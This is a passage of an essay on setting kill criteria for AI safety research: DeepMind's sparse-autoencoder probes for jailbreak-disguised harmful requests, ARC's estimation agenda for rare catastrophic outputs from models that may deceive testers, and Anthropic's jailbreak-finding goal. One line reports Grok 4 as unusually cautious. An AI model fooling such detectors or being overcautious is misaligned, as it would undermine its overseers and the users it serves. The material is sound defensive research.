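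As a criterion, the list did not specify what action should follow from the results, and Casper was both forecaster and judge. "The next paper" is also a poor deadline, because a lab decides what goes into a paper. Manifold's question had a fixed date. For it to resolve to "yes", someone had to publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten by May 26, 2025, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no", which was never in much doubt because a "yes" required at least five of the seven long shots.

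### Testing SAEs on harmful requests

By autumn 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind were also looking for practical evidence. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had opened a public forecasting question on whether SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. In October, forecasters put the chance at 63%. *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024), presented at a NeurIPS workshop that winter, reviewed how well the method had worked so far.

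For its own test, the team wanted a task that it could measure objectively, that other people cared about, and that might favour SAEs. It chose detecting harmful requests, including ones that users had disguised in unfamiliar ways. An ordinary linear probe can use all 3,584 neurons, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful components should be less prone to this, so the team predicted that SAE probes would generalise better to new data.

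Smith and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 examples from one collection of harmful requests and another of harmless ones. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and made others harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The final test used 3,850 examples from other collections, including two jailbreaks and two harmless task changes that were not in the training data.

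The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the new data. A probe using a single SAE component couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 components, SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

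Gemma Scope's SAEs had not been trained on real chat replies, which might have put them at a disadvantage, so the team then trained some SAEs on chats. This closed only about half of the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, this lowered the AUROC by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on new data, so the information lost in the reconstruction mattered mainly when the requests changed.

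SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the SAE components that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers corrected this and similar flaws before comparing the probes, so part of the linear probe's excellent score is due to SAEs.

The failure was hard to interpret. The SAEs might have missed the right concepts, or "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. A probe might also use components for accidental patterns as easily as components for meaningful ones. Smith and colleagues became less sure that even a perfect SAE should have won. If they had asked beforehand what a failure would refute, they might have noticed this problem or added a second task that relied on a different assumption.

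### Tests of steering and probing

Two other research groups published broader comparisons in early 2025. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could detect a concept in a text and steer a model towards writing about it, using 500 concepts taken from the labels on Gemma Scope's components. For steering, a language model rated whether the output included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is zero if the text fails completely on any of the three.

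| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE component chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE component chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing components with labelled examples raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of its disadvantage in detection came from the components' poor labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. But the same labelled examples can be used to train a probe, which takes less compute and scored slightly higher. In steering, SAEs beat the linear probe, but both scored far below asking the model to write about the concept.

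*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on 113 datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. It tested whether someone who chooses the method that does best on a validation set would get better results on new examples if SAE probes were among the options. SAE probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score.

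The researchers expected SAEs to help more when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but found no average gain in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary probe. One SAE probe had to recognise the phrase "living room" after the researchers changed the language of the text. One of the eight components it used seemed to respond to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant component raised the probe's AUROC by 0.024.

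In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and describe how promising results kept disappearing. When they let SAE probes combine information from every word in a text, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they let the baseline do the same, the share fell to 8.7%. They also found no statistically significant improvement from newer SAE designs, which suggests that the field's gains in reconstruction had not carried over to probing.

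One reader objected that even an ideal SAE might fail this test, because the model may not store a concept such as logical entailment as a simple direction at the layer the researchers studied. An ordinary probe can still combine hundreds of weak clues, while an SAE probe is limited to a few components. Another commenter agreed that testing only one layer somewhat favours ordinary probes, but doubted that it made a big difference.

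These studies are less independent of Google DeepMind's test than they may appear. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who worked on that test, also co-wrote the paper with Kantamneni and Engels. All three projects relied heavily on Gemma Scope, so an unusual weakness in it could have affected every result. Wu and colleagues' paper is the best outside check because it came from another institution and tested a different use.

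### A decision without a stopping rule

Smith and colleagues found their own probing results disheartening, but "not enough to pivot on their own". They were also influenced by the two comparisons above and by a study in which Eoin Farrell and colleagues tried to make a model forget dangerous biological knowledge. SAEs did worse than existing methods there too. The few clear successes mostly involved simple concepts, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code). The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat baselines.

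Smith and colleagues do not mention a stopping rule set before the test. They do say they would have counted it a success if SAEs had beaten the baseline or come close to it while working in a noticeably different way. A failure would at least have given them a test for future SAEs. They did not say how many failures would change the team's priorities, so the team made that decision by judgement after the results came in.

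Using judgement instead of a fixed rule let the team take account of papers that nobody had planned for. The case also shows that researchers can cut back an agenda they have invested in without having promised to do so in advance. But it is only one case, and teams that continue when they should have stopped rarely publish an account of their mistake.

The team stopped giving priority to basic research on SAEs but kept them as a tool, and turned to other subjects such as comparing models before and after training. It said it might return to SAE research if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the method's main problems. It gave no measure for either condition, so the decision to restart would also be a matter of judgement. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which the post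 cites, gives a longer list of the method's problems.

### Looking for concepts nobody has named

The main reply to these results is that the researchers tested SAEs on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (ICML 2026) that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. An earlier version, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025), appeared three months after the Google DeepMind post. The distinction explains much of the evidence. To train a probe for harmful intent, you have to know that you are looking for harmful intent and collect examples of it, which you can't do if you don't know what is wrong with the model.

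Google DeepMind largely agrees. It calls SAEs a powerful tool for finding unexpected things inside models, such as planning ahead and the hidden goal in Marks and colleagues' auditing game. In a companion post on research directions, it describes how another group ran open models on Grok 4's answers and used SAEs to look for patterns. The group found that Grok 4 was unusually cautious compared with other frontier models.

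Researchers also need a baseline for judging SAEs as a discovery tool. In the auditing game, searching the training data by meaning, which doesn't require an SAE, also worked well. As with audits, researchers could test the defence by giving SAEs to only one of two similar groups and comparing how many of each group's findings later experiments confirm. A few impressive discoveries can't replace this comparison, because nobody knows what the same people would have found by reading the model's answers.

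Samuel Marks defended SAEs on different grounds in the discussion of Google DeepMind's post. He argued that they could help when researchers know which concept they want to remove but have no data that separates it from the one they want to keep. For example, a classifier might learn to guess people's professions from biographies in which gender and profession always go together. Marks and colleagues had used SAE components to remove the influence of gender without any examples that separated the two. Other researchers then found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones, but he still thought few other techniques could attempt this kind of problem.

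### SAEs in 2026

Researchers have kept using SAEs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe them as widely used but question a common assumption behind them, that concepts are independent directions. Growing evidence suggests that many concepts lie along curved surfaces. The days of the week, for instance, may form a loop. An SAE might split such a loop into several components, none of which represents the whole.

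Steering with SAEs has improved. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that bad labels had made SAEs look worse in *AxBench* than they were. Using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, they looked for components whose activity matched users' tags, such as "baseball". With these labels, SAEs steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA for several of the site's forums, though not as well as prompting. However, they kept at most the 50 best matches from each forum, so although some components steer well, a user who needs a particular concept may not find a good component for it. They also describe steering with SAEs as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less useful in products than in research.

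On this evidence, Google DeepMind's decision still looks right. The team cut back on improving reconstruction, and the experiment with artificial data has since given another reason to doubt reconstruction as a measure. The team kept using SAEs for discovery, where SAEs have had most of their successes. The best evidence so far that the decision was a false stop came 14 months later, from Jørgensen and Hansen, but it only shows SAEs matching an existing method on one task. Some doubt remains, because a well-known team's exit may have discouraged the people who would have found something better.

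### A criterion for early 2024

Suppose the team had written the following criterion on March 1, 2024. It uses only tasks and baselines that researchers already knew about.

| Part | What the team could have written |
|---|---|
| Claim | SAE components match the model's own concepts well enough to make practical tasks easier |
| Measure | Results on three tasks: detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful request, steering a model towards a topic, and removing dangerous knowledge |
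| Baseline | The best simple method for each task, tuned with as much effort as the SAE |
| Threshold | A clear win on at least one task, using test data that the team has not seen |
| Deadline | August 31, 2024 |
| Action | Stop work on better reconstruction and move most of the team to other projects, but keep using existing SAEs for discovery |
| Person who decides | A research lead who does not work on SAEs |

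Three tasks would have been much more informative than one. Suppose a transformative method has a 60% chance of winning on each task, a disappointing one has a 10% chance, and the results are independent. Someone who began with even odds would give SAEs a 31% chance of being transformative after one loss, but only 8% after three. The true figure after three losses would be somewhat higher, because the results would all depend on the same SAEs and so would not be fully independent.

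The kill criterion would probably have been met on August 31, 2024, about seven months before the team announced its decision. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which were new that month, later performed worse than simple methods at both probing and steering. Earlier SAEs would probably have done no better.

This estimate benefits from hindsight, because SAEs are now known to have struggled on the three tasks. If the team had instead chosen the task of stopping a model from writing regular expressions, SAEs might have passed. They might also have passed against a weak baseline, as they briefly seemed to for Kantamneni and Engels. An outsider would have needed to approve both the tasks and the baselines before the work began.

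The action the team committed to would have mattered as much as the date. If the team had promised to end all work with SAEs, it would have stopped before that November, when Ferrando and Obeso published their discovery of components that track whether a model recognises a person or thing. With a deadline of June 30, the team might have cancelled Gemma Scope before releasing it, and other researchers would not have had the SAEs they used to find out how well the method worked.

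## Setting criteria for theoretical research: the Alignment Research Center and others

A theoretical team can prove new theorems every year without learning whether they help make AI safe. Until the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the matching sampling principle (MSP) in 2025, it had "no particular benchmark" for judging whether its methods were good enough, ARC's Eric Neyman wrote that November. Under the MSP, ARC judges its methods by whether they match random sampling.

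Sampling is a convenient pass mark because it works on any network and mathematicians know how large its error will be. They can compare a new method with it by proof as well as by experiment.

### Why ARC wants to beat sampling

ARC imagines attaching a detector to an AI model. The detector reads the model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, so its average over the inputs the model might receive is the chance of a catastrophe. Developers would train the model to lower this chance, while a second system searched for kinds of input that raise it. Both steps require measuring a chance that may be extremely small.

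Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The chance that it returns 1 is then one in 10¹⁸. ARC estimates that testers who only sampled the model's behaviour would need roughly 10¹⁸ inputs to discover this, while testers who knew the conditions were independent could measure each one separately, using about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the results. The answer would be rough, because each condition would hold only about once in its million inputs. Measuring each chance to within about 10% would take about 100 million inputs per condition, which is still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

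The estimate is accurate only if the conditions are independent. If a deceptive model makes all three hold at once, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. An estimator must therefore correctly account for how the parts of a network interact.

### How the principle works

The quantity to estimate is E[*M*(*x*)], the average output of a network *M* over random inputs *x*. The sampling method runs the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the results, which gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, it uses 10,000 inputs. If the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the variance is 0.25, and the estimate will typically be off by about 0.005.

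ARC conjectures that every network architecture has an estimator, *G*, that does at least as well by deduction. *G* receives the network's learned numbers (its parameters), the value of ε and an explanation of the network's structure. The explanation can be different for each network, but it can't be longer than a fixed multiple of the list of parameters. Nobody needs to be able to read it, and ARC thinks it may be as incomprehensible as the network itself. *G* can take as long as the sampling method would, up to a constant factor, and its error must satisfy

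(*G* − E[*M*(*x*)])² ≤ ε² × Var[*M*(*x*)].

This version has a loophole, which ARC points out itself. The explanation could simply state the answer, and *G* could copy it. To close the loophole, ARC gives the network a second input, *c*, which stands for the context. The explanation has to be the same for every context, and *G* has to be accurate on average over randomly chosen ones:

E*c*[(*G* − E*x*[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² × E*c*[Var*x*[*M*(*c*, *x*)]].

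With 100 bits of context there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, so a short explanation can't list all the answers. ARC doesn't require accuracy in every context, because a context could contain any computer program, and the explanation couldn't describe all possible programs in advance.

The last requirement is that *G* must be *mechanistic*, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, *G*'s estimate must not rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, so it has about a million possible inputs. A simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at about 0.0001, because it would count the 100 ones and, without a structural reason to expect more, keep the estimate of 0 for the other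 inputs. Its estimate could change if the explanation showed why the network always outputs 1.

ARC requires the method to be mechanistic because it is worried about models that behave well on every input their testers try and badly on others. Without this requirement, the principle would be trivially true, because random sampling meets the limits on time and error by definition.

ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling because some networks have little structure to exploit. For example, a network's output might depend on ten input bits in an effectively random way, so that finding its exact average requires checking all 1,024 combinations. An estimator with time to check only 512 can assume that half of the others give a 1. Its typical error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of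 structure, but it hasn't proved that matching sampling everywhere would lead to them.

### From half-spaces to trained networks

ARC tests the principle on a series of problems, most of them much simpler than a commercial AI model.

| Problem | Status |
|---|---|
| Random half-spaces | Solved by November 2025, with details published in May 2026 |
| Random multilayer networks | Solved for wide networks of fixed depth in May 2026, but not for deep ones |
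| Two-layer networks with a trained second layer | Substantial partial progress by November 2025 |
| Random recurrent networks | Open in November 2025, and probably much harder |
| Trained networks in general | Open, even for some with a few hundred parameters |

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In the half-space problem, ARC picks several at random, all with boundaries through the same central point, and asks what share of directions lies inside all of them. In two dimensions, two half-spaces share a quarter of all directions if the arrows that define them are at right angles, and a third if the arrows are 60 degrees apart. With many half-spaces in many dimensions, the share is much harder to calculate. ARC cares about this share because it is also the chance that every neuron in a random one-layer network is active.

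ARC's algorithm adds one half-space at a time. An exact description of the overlap would soon become too large, so after each step the algorithm approximates it as closely as possible with a polynomial of limited degree. In 100 dimensions, it can use polynomials of degree three in the time a million samples would take. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, apply the same idea to other problems, such as counting the solutions to random logic puzzles. They say such problems are often easy enough to solve but hard enough that ARC learns new methods from them.

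The next problem concerns random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are untrained networks that pass their input through several layers of neurons. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes an algorithm that calculates each layer's statistics from those of the layer before. It tracks the average output of each neuron and how groups of neurons vary together, and ignores relationships that contribute too little to justify computing them. In a network with *n* neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², while the algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε². For any given depth, the algorithm must therefore be faster than sampling once the network is wide enough.

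Hilton also reports tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The best versions of the algorithm beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation. The results for rare outputs, which sampling tends to miss, matter more for safety. With about as much computation as running *N* samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100*N*) to within 30%.

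Trained networks are harder. In the two-layer problem, training might make relationships among many neurons more important than those among a few, so an algorithm can't safely ignore relationships among many neurons. ARC's approach puts the most useful information about these relationships into the explanation, but it still needed an efficient way to add up their effects. Recurrent networks reuse the same parameters at every step, so even random ones can develop complicated structure. ARC thinks handling random recurrent networks might be major progress towards proving the principle in general.

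*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) gives the best idea of how far ARC has to go. It presents trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, whereas commercial models have billions. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC failed to fully understand the next one it studied seriously, which has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. Hilton writes that merely matching sampling on most of the larger networks would be "a major research breakthrough".

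ARC also has a stricter definition of full understanding, based on how much of a network's performance remains surprising after someone has explained it. It has increasingly set this definition aside in favour of matching sampling, which it generally considers easier. Matching sampling is a more practical goal, but achieving it wouldn't mean that ARC had completely reverse-engineered a network.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

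In mid-2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave outsiders a chance to beat its methods. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited people to estimate the average outputs of random MLPs, using any method and as much AI help as they wanted. ARC "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. It ran the contest with the competition platform AIcrowd, which scored entries by squared error and rewarded those that used less computation.

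ARC already knew that its methods broke down in deep networks. The warm-up round used eight layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase to 32. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to wider, shallower networks to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

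| Test | Neurons per layer | Layers | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's own paper | 256 | 4 | ARC's method, compared with plain sampling |
| Warm-up round | 256 | 8 | Variants of ARC's method, combined with trained networks |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | Mostly variations of sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | Entries closed on October 17, with winners due on November 15 |

Phase 2 has the same ratio of depth to width as the networks in ARC's paper, one layer per 64 neurons of width. ARC had said from the start that it expected to change the dimensions, and it would learn little about mechanistic methods from a contest that everyone wins by sampling. But anyone judging the agenda by the contest should give Phase 1 as much weight as Phase 2. A mechanistic win at 16 layers would show that these methods can handle wider, shallower networks, though it would not change the result at 32 layers.

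The Phase 1 result doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because the principle compares mechanistic methods with plain random sampling. Many contestants used better versions of sampling, such as running the network on a fixed set of inputs spread evenly across the possibilities. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey written with help from a language model, describes a team that tried both mechanistic and sampling methods. On 32-layer networks, the team's mechanistic method had 77% less error than a version of ARC's, but 7.94 times the error of a method based on evenly spread inputs.

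The result also doesn't contradict ARC's prediction about the "best possible" algorithms, since someone may find a better one later. ARC could have made the prediction a criterion by naming the depth, the width and a date by which a mechanistic entry should be leading. It could also have said what it would do if none was.

The contest also showed that it is hard to design a measure people can't cheat. ARC warned at the start that contestants could tamper with the program that counted their calculations. The census reports that the last public rescoring of Phase 1 removed the two leading entries, whose accuracy no published technique could explain. The earlier rules had allowed but penalized calculation outside the counting program, and AIcrowd banned it for Phase 2.

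### What random networks can show about trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step is to update the estimate as training adds structure, which Hilton expects to be much harder. ARC also believes that the messiness of a random network remains after training, so a method that can't handle random networks is unlikely to work on trained ones.

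If this is right, random networks are more useful as a kill criterion than as a milestone. A method could work perfectly on them and still fail on the structure that training adds, which is where deception would be. Success on random networks would therefore be weak evidence that the plan works, while lasting failure would be a serious problem for the whole plan. ARC's researchers have said informally that if no adequate method exists for random networks, they want to find out soon and give up on the project. That is close to a kill criterion, and the contest provides a way to measure it. But failing to find a method doesn't prove that none exists, so ARC would still have to say how much effort without success is enough to justify giving up.

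ARC accepts that a trained network may be easier to analyse than a random one, but only if it has trained for so long that it settles on a very simple algorithm. ARC's experience with the 432-parameter network suggests that ordinary training doesn't simplify networks enough, though one network is not much evidence. If ordinary training does simplify them enough, a skeptic could argue that ARC has the order wrong.

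### An attempt to replace the word "mechanistic"

The missing definition of "mechanistic" is a serious flaw in a criterion, because two people can agree on an estimator's speed and accuracy and still disagree about whether it passes. Neyman said in 2025 that ARC's researchers had strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic that the principle could guide their work. Relying on those opinions works inside ARC, but it makes ARC the judge of its own milestone. Without a definition, nobody can strictly disprove the principle either, because a disproof would have to show that no mechanistic estimator works.

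ARC tried to find a formal substitute for the term "mechanistic". *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes a conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always does better than sampling by at least a small margin. The paper measures performance by *cumulative squared error*, which adds up an estimator's squared errors as its budget grows. After *t* samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/*t*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A finite total requires the error to fall slightly faster. If such estimators always existed, ARC might have been able to ask AI systems to search for any estimator with a finite total, without explaining what "mechanistic" means.

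The researchers found estimators like this for several problems, including one about random logic puzzles. After about six months, just as they were about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. ARC verified it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture about how often an estimator has to consult its input. The main conjecture, about computing time, is very likely false too, though a full disproof may need an extra assumption.

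ARC stopped prioritizing this direction and reported the result on December 4, 2026. A precise conjecture has a built-in kill criterion, a counterexample, and here it worked well. The researchers studied the counterexample and concluded that it was a fundamental obstacle, although they could have argued that it exploited a technicality.

They were harder on themselves about the time they had spent, which was around a person-year. They called the effort "a strategic mistake, even ex ante", because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving a formal problem like this. A team with a similar conjecture could now give it to an AI system first and set a limit on how long people will work on it in the meantime. Without a limit, mathematicians could spend decades on a conjecture that nobody can prove or disprove.

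Hilton and colleagues say the counterexample makes them only slightly less confident in the matching sampling principle and in ARC's agenda overall. That is reasonable, since the failed conjecture was stronger than the principle and was mainly meant as a convenient tool. But it is easier to call an update small once the result is known, so ARC's judgement would be more convincing if ARC had written down beforehand how much a counterexample would matter.

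Even if the conjecture had been true, it would have been an imperfect substitute. *Quasi-Monte Carlo* methods, which spread their inputs evenly, often beat random sampling in the same way, but they aren't mechanistic. An AI system searching for a finite total might well have found such a method, much as the contestants did in Phase 1.

Rare events might provide a better test. Suppose an outsider builds networks that misbehave on about one input in a hundred million, and gives ARC's estimator only enough computing time to run a million inputs. Ordinary sampling will miss the misbehaviour 99% of the time. If the estimator can distinguish these networks from similar ones that never misbehave, it is useful whether or not anyone calls it mechanistic. The test isn't perfect, since a method that searches cleverly for bad inputs might also pass, but safety researchers would want that method anyway.

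### Finding the explanation

The matching sampling principle guarantees that a good explanation exists, but not that anyone can find it. David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treated the search for explanations as a separate obstacle in a series of posts about ARC's agenda. On its blog, ARC introduced the series as an examination of several obstacles it faces.

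One reason for concern is that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does with each input. If someone could scramble a neural network this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. Developers probably don't scramble networks on purpose when they train them, but ARC wants methods that would work even in the worst case.

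ARC's answer is what it calls the "train and explain" version of the principle, in which a second algorithm observes each step of the network's training and builds up the explanation as the network's structure develops. This algorithm can take about as long as the training itself. If it takes exactly as long, developers would need twice as much computing power, which Neyman considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

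This reply turns the obstacle into another conjecture, which the two-layer problem is meant to test. It also means that a regulator or outside auditor could use the method only if the developer cooperated from the start of training, because the finished model alone would give them no record from which to build an explanation. ARC's Michael Winer notes that Matolcsi's posts appeared before much of what ARC now considers central to its agenda. But Winer's June 2026 account lists the search for structure among the unsolved parts.

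ARC would also have to deal with real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. Deduction can't establish how often people ask for homework help, so ARC would learn that from data and reason mechanistically only about the model. Winer justifies this by arguing that training may have shaped the model to fool people, which isn't a concern with nature. ARC has spent little time on the problem of real inputs, and has recently spent even less on what the model should be aligned to. It also hopes to detect when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture. A proof of the matching sampling principle would therefore complete one part of the plan, and the other parts need their own criteria.

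### When does continued failure become a red flag?

Winer gives a "huge red flag" warning about the search for structure, and also admits that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". The warning sets no deadline and specifies no action, but these are only part of what separates it from a kill criterion.

It isn't clear when the failure began. Winer says the search for structure is among the oldest parts of ARC's agenda, so if the failure is counted from the start of that search, it had already lasted years when he wrote this. It could also be counted from when the matching sampling principle made the problem more concrete. Two people at ARC could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the red flag had already appeared or was still years away.

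It is also unclear which problems count. Five months earlier, ARC had said that it more or less understood a trained network with 32 parameters. Winer apparently doesn't count this as a non-trivial problem that ARC fully understands, which suggests that his standard is higher, but he doesn't say what it is. If ARC solves a 60-parameter network next year, its supporters and critics could disagree about whether that is a good toy example or a trivial one.

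ARC could settle these questions with a test on trained networks of 100 to 500 parameters. An outsider would train ten of them on tasks that ARC hadn't seen, and record every step. ARC's algorithms would have to find explanations and then match sampling. An independent mathematician would decide whether the methods were mechanistic. Success on five networks would be a good milestone, but falling short of five would be a poor kill criterion, because success on even one or two might be a breakthrough. A fairer kill criterion would be failure on all ten by the end of 2027. If that happened, ARC could commit to moving most of the people who work on trained networks to something else.

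The end of 2027 may be a reasonable deadline even for a mathematical programme, because ARC is now preparing for AI systems that are even better at solving technical problems and could try far more ideas in a year than its researchers could alone. If the systems still couldn't handle a single small network, the failure would be stronger evidence than the same failure in 2025, unless ARC still couldn't explain to them what it was looking for. In that case the failure would count mainly against ARC's concepts of structure and explanation, and ARC would have to decide whether to spend another year improving those concepts.

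### Developmental interpretability and The Plan

Two other agendas with a large theoretical part allow early feedback in different ways. In 2023, Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues proposed *developmental interpretability*, which aims to understand neural networks by studying how structure forms during training. They suspected that much of this structure appears in distinct transitions, and proposed using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to help detect them. Their idea is easier to test than ARC's principle because researchers can train a small network in hours and look for transitions.

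Hoogland and colleagues later found that small language models do develop in stages. In one stage, the models form induction heads, parts of a network that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Other researchers had already described a sudden change in training when induction heads form, so detecting it again was a good check that the method worked, and failing to detect it would have been alarming. But the result is weaker evidence that the method can find dangerous structure nobody knows about, which a criterion for the whole agenda would have to test.

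John Wentworth, an independent researcher, posted *The Plan* in 2021 and has posted yearly updates since. Much of his work concerns *natural abstractions*, the idea that very different minds, including AI systems, tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts, such as "tree". If so, researchers might be able to find human concepts inside an AI system and use them to specify what it should do.

A yearly update gives a theorist a fixed date for looking back, which Winer's red flag lacks. But the update doesn't set a threshold, and theorists reviewing their own plans can nearly always find some progress to report. A simple improvement would be to end each update with two or three results expected by the next one and a probability for each, as Stephen Casper did for Anthropic's paper on sparse autoencoders. One should be a result whose absence would make the theorist consider dropping the direction,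 as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute eventually dropped its own.

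## Recording, changing and enforcing criteria

Suppose the June criterion for the lie detector is in a shared document that anyone on the project can edit. In May, the detector leads the probe by three points, and someone lowers the required lead from five points to three for a reason that seems good at the time. By July, nobody remembers the original requirement.

A team has to decide at the start who can see the criterion, who can change it and who will judge the result. Anthropic has made many of these choices in public. It first published its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals, in February 2026 and had logged 12 updates to it by October 19 (Anthropic, 2026).

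### What became of Anthropic's goals

When Anthropic completes a goal or changes it substantially, it keeps the old wording in an archive, *Previous goals* (2026). The table covers the archived goals on alignment and interpretability, and the "moonshot" projects (long-shot research on protecting models from the world's best-resourced attackers). It also includes a goal on data retention, which is how long the company keeps records of how customers use its models.

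| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all bug bounty participants together | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Completed October 6, 2026 |
| Keep Claude's public constitution up to date and check training data against it | October 1, 2026 | Moderate | Constitution up to date; data check no longer routine; goal retired October 19 |
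| Assess each major model's alignment by methods other than interpretability | October 1, 2026 | High | Assessments in place, with less adversarial testing than intended; goal retired October 19 |
| Use interpretability to learn more than behavioural tests show | October 1, 2026 | Moderate | Evidence in all recent system cards, but no comparison in the update; goal retired October 19 |
| Choose one to three moonshot projects | April 1, 2026 | High | Two projects under way by April 2 |
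| Moonshot: first phase of planning an extremely secure research environment | May 15, later September 30, 2026 | None | "Broadly achieved", without a focus on physical security |
| Moonshot: prototype that proves which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | None | Achieved, under a new name |
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | High | Completed March 29; no follow-up goal |

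These eight rows come from four archived goals, and a fifth archived goal covers policy proposals. None of the five includes a consequence for failure, and neither do the summaries of the five goals that are still open. The Roadmap therefore contains milestones but no kill criteria. Anthropic comes closest when it promises a decision or an explanation. It promised to choose its next steps within two weeks of finishing the first phase of the secure-environment project, and warned that it might then give the project lower priority. It will also publish either a proposal for a policy framework on the pace of AI development or its reasons for not making one, by January 15, 2027.

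Anthropic stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The constitution is the document that describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Comparing a new check with existing ones is sensible, but a check can find nothing either because the data is clean or because the check is bad at finding problems. Anthropic could distinguish between these by planting a few known violations in the sample, though it doesn't mention having done so.

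The test changed slightly between the promise and the result even for the red-teaming goal on jailbreaks, which was the clearest success. In February, Anthropic planned to focus on safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison it reported in October covers only biological ones. Including chemical weapons is unlikely to have reversed such a one-sided result, but an outside judge would probably have asked about them.

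The confidence ratings would be more useful as numbers. Anthropic more or less met the goals in which it had high confidence. Of the three with moderate confidence, it clearly met one, stopped part of another, and did not publish the comparison needed to judge the third. If "moderate" can mean anything from 50% to 80%, Anthropic could meet either five or eight of ten such goals, and no one could say its ratings were wrong.

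Retiring the constitution goal left the Roadmap without a dated goal for alignment. Anthropic says it is reflecting on which alignment goals are most effective, and for now promises only to keep publishing the current constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on it. This reflection may lead to better goals, but the gap is awkwardly timed, because Anthropic also considers it plausible, elsewhere in the Roadmap, that its systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

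### Logging a change

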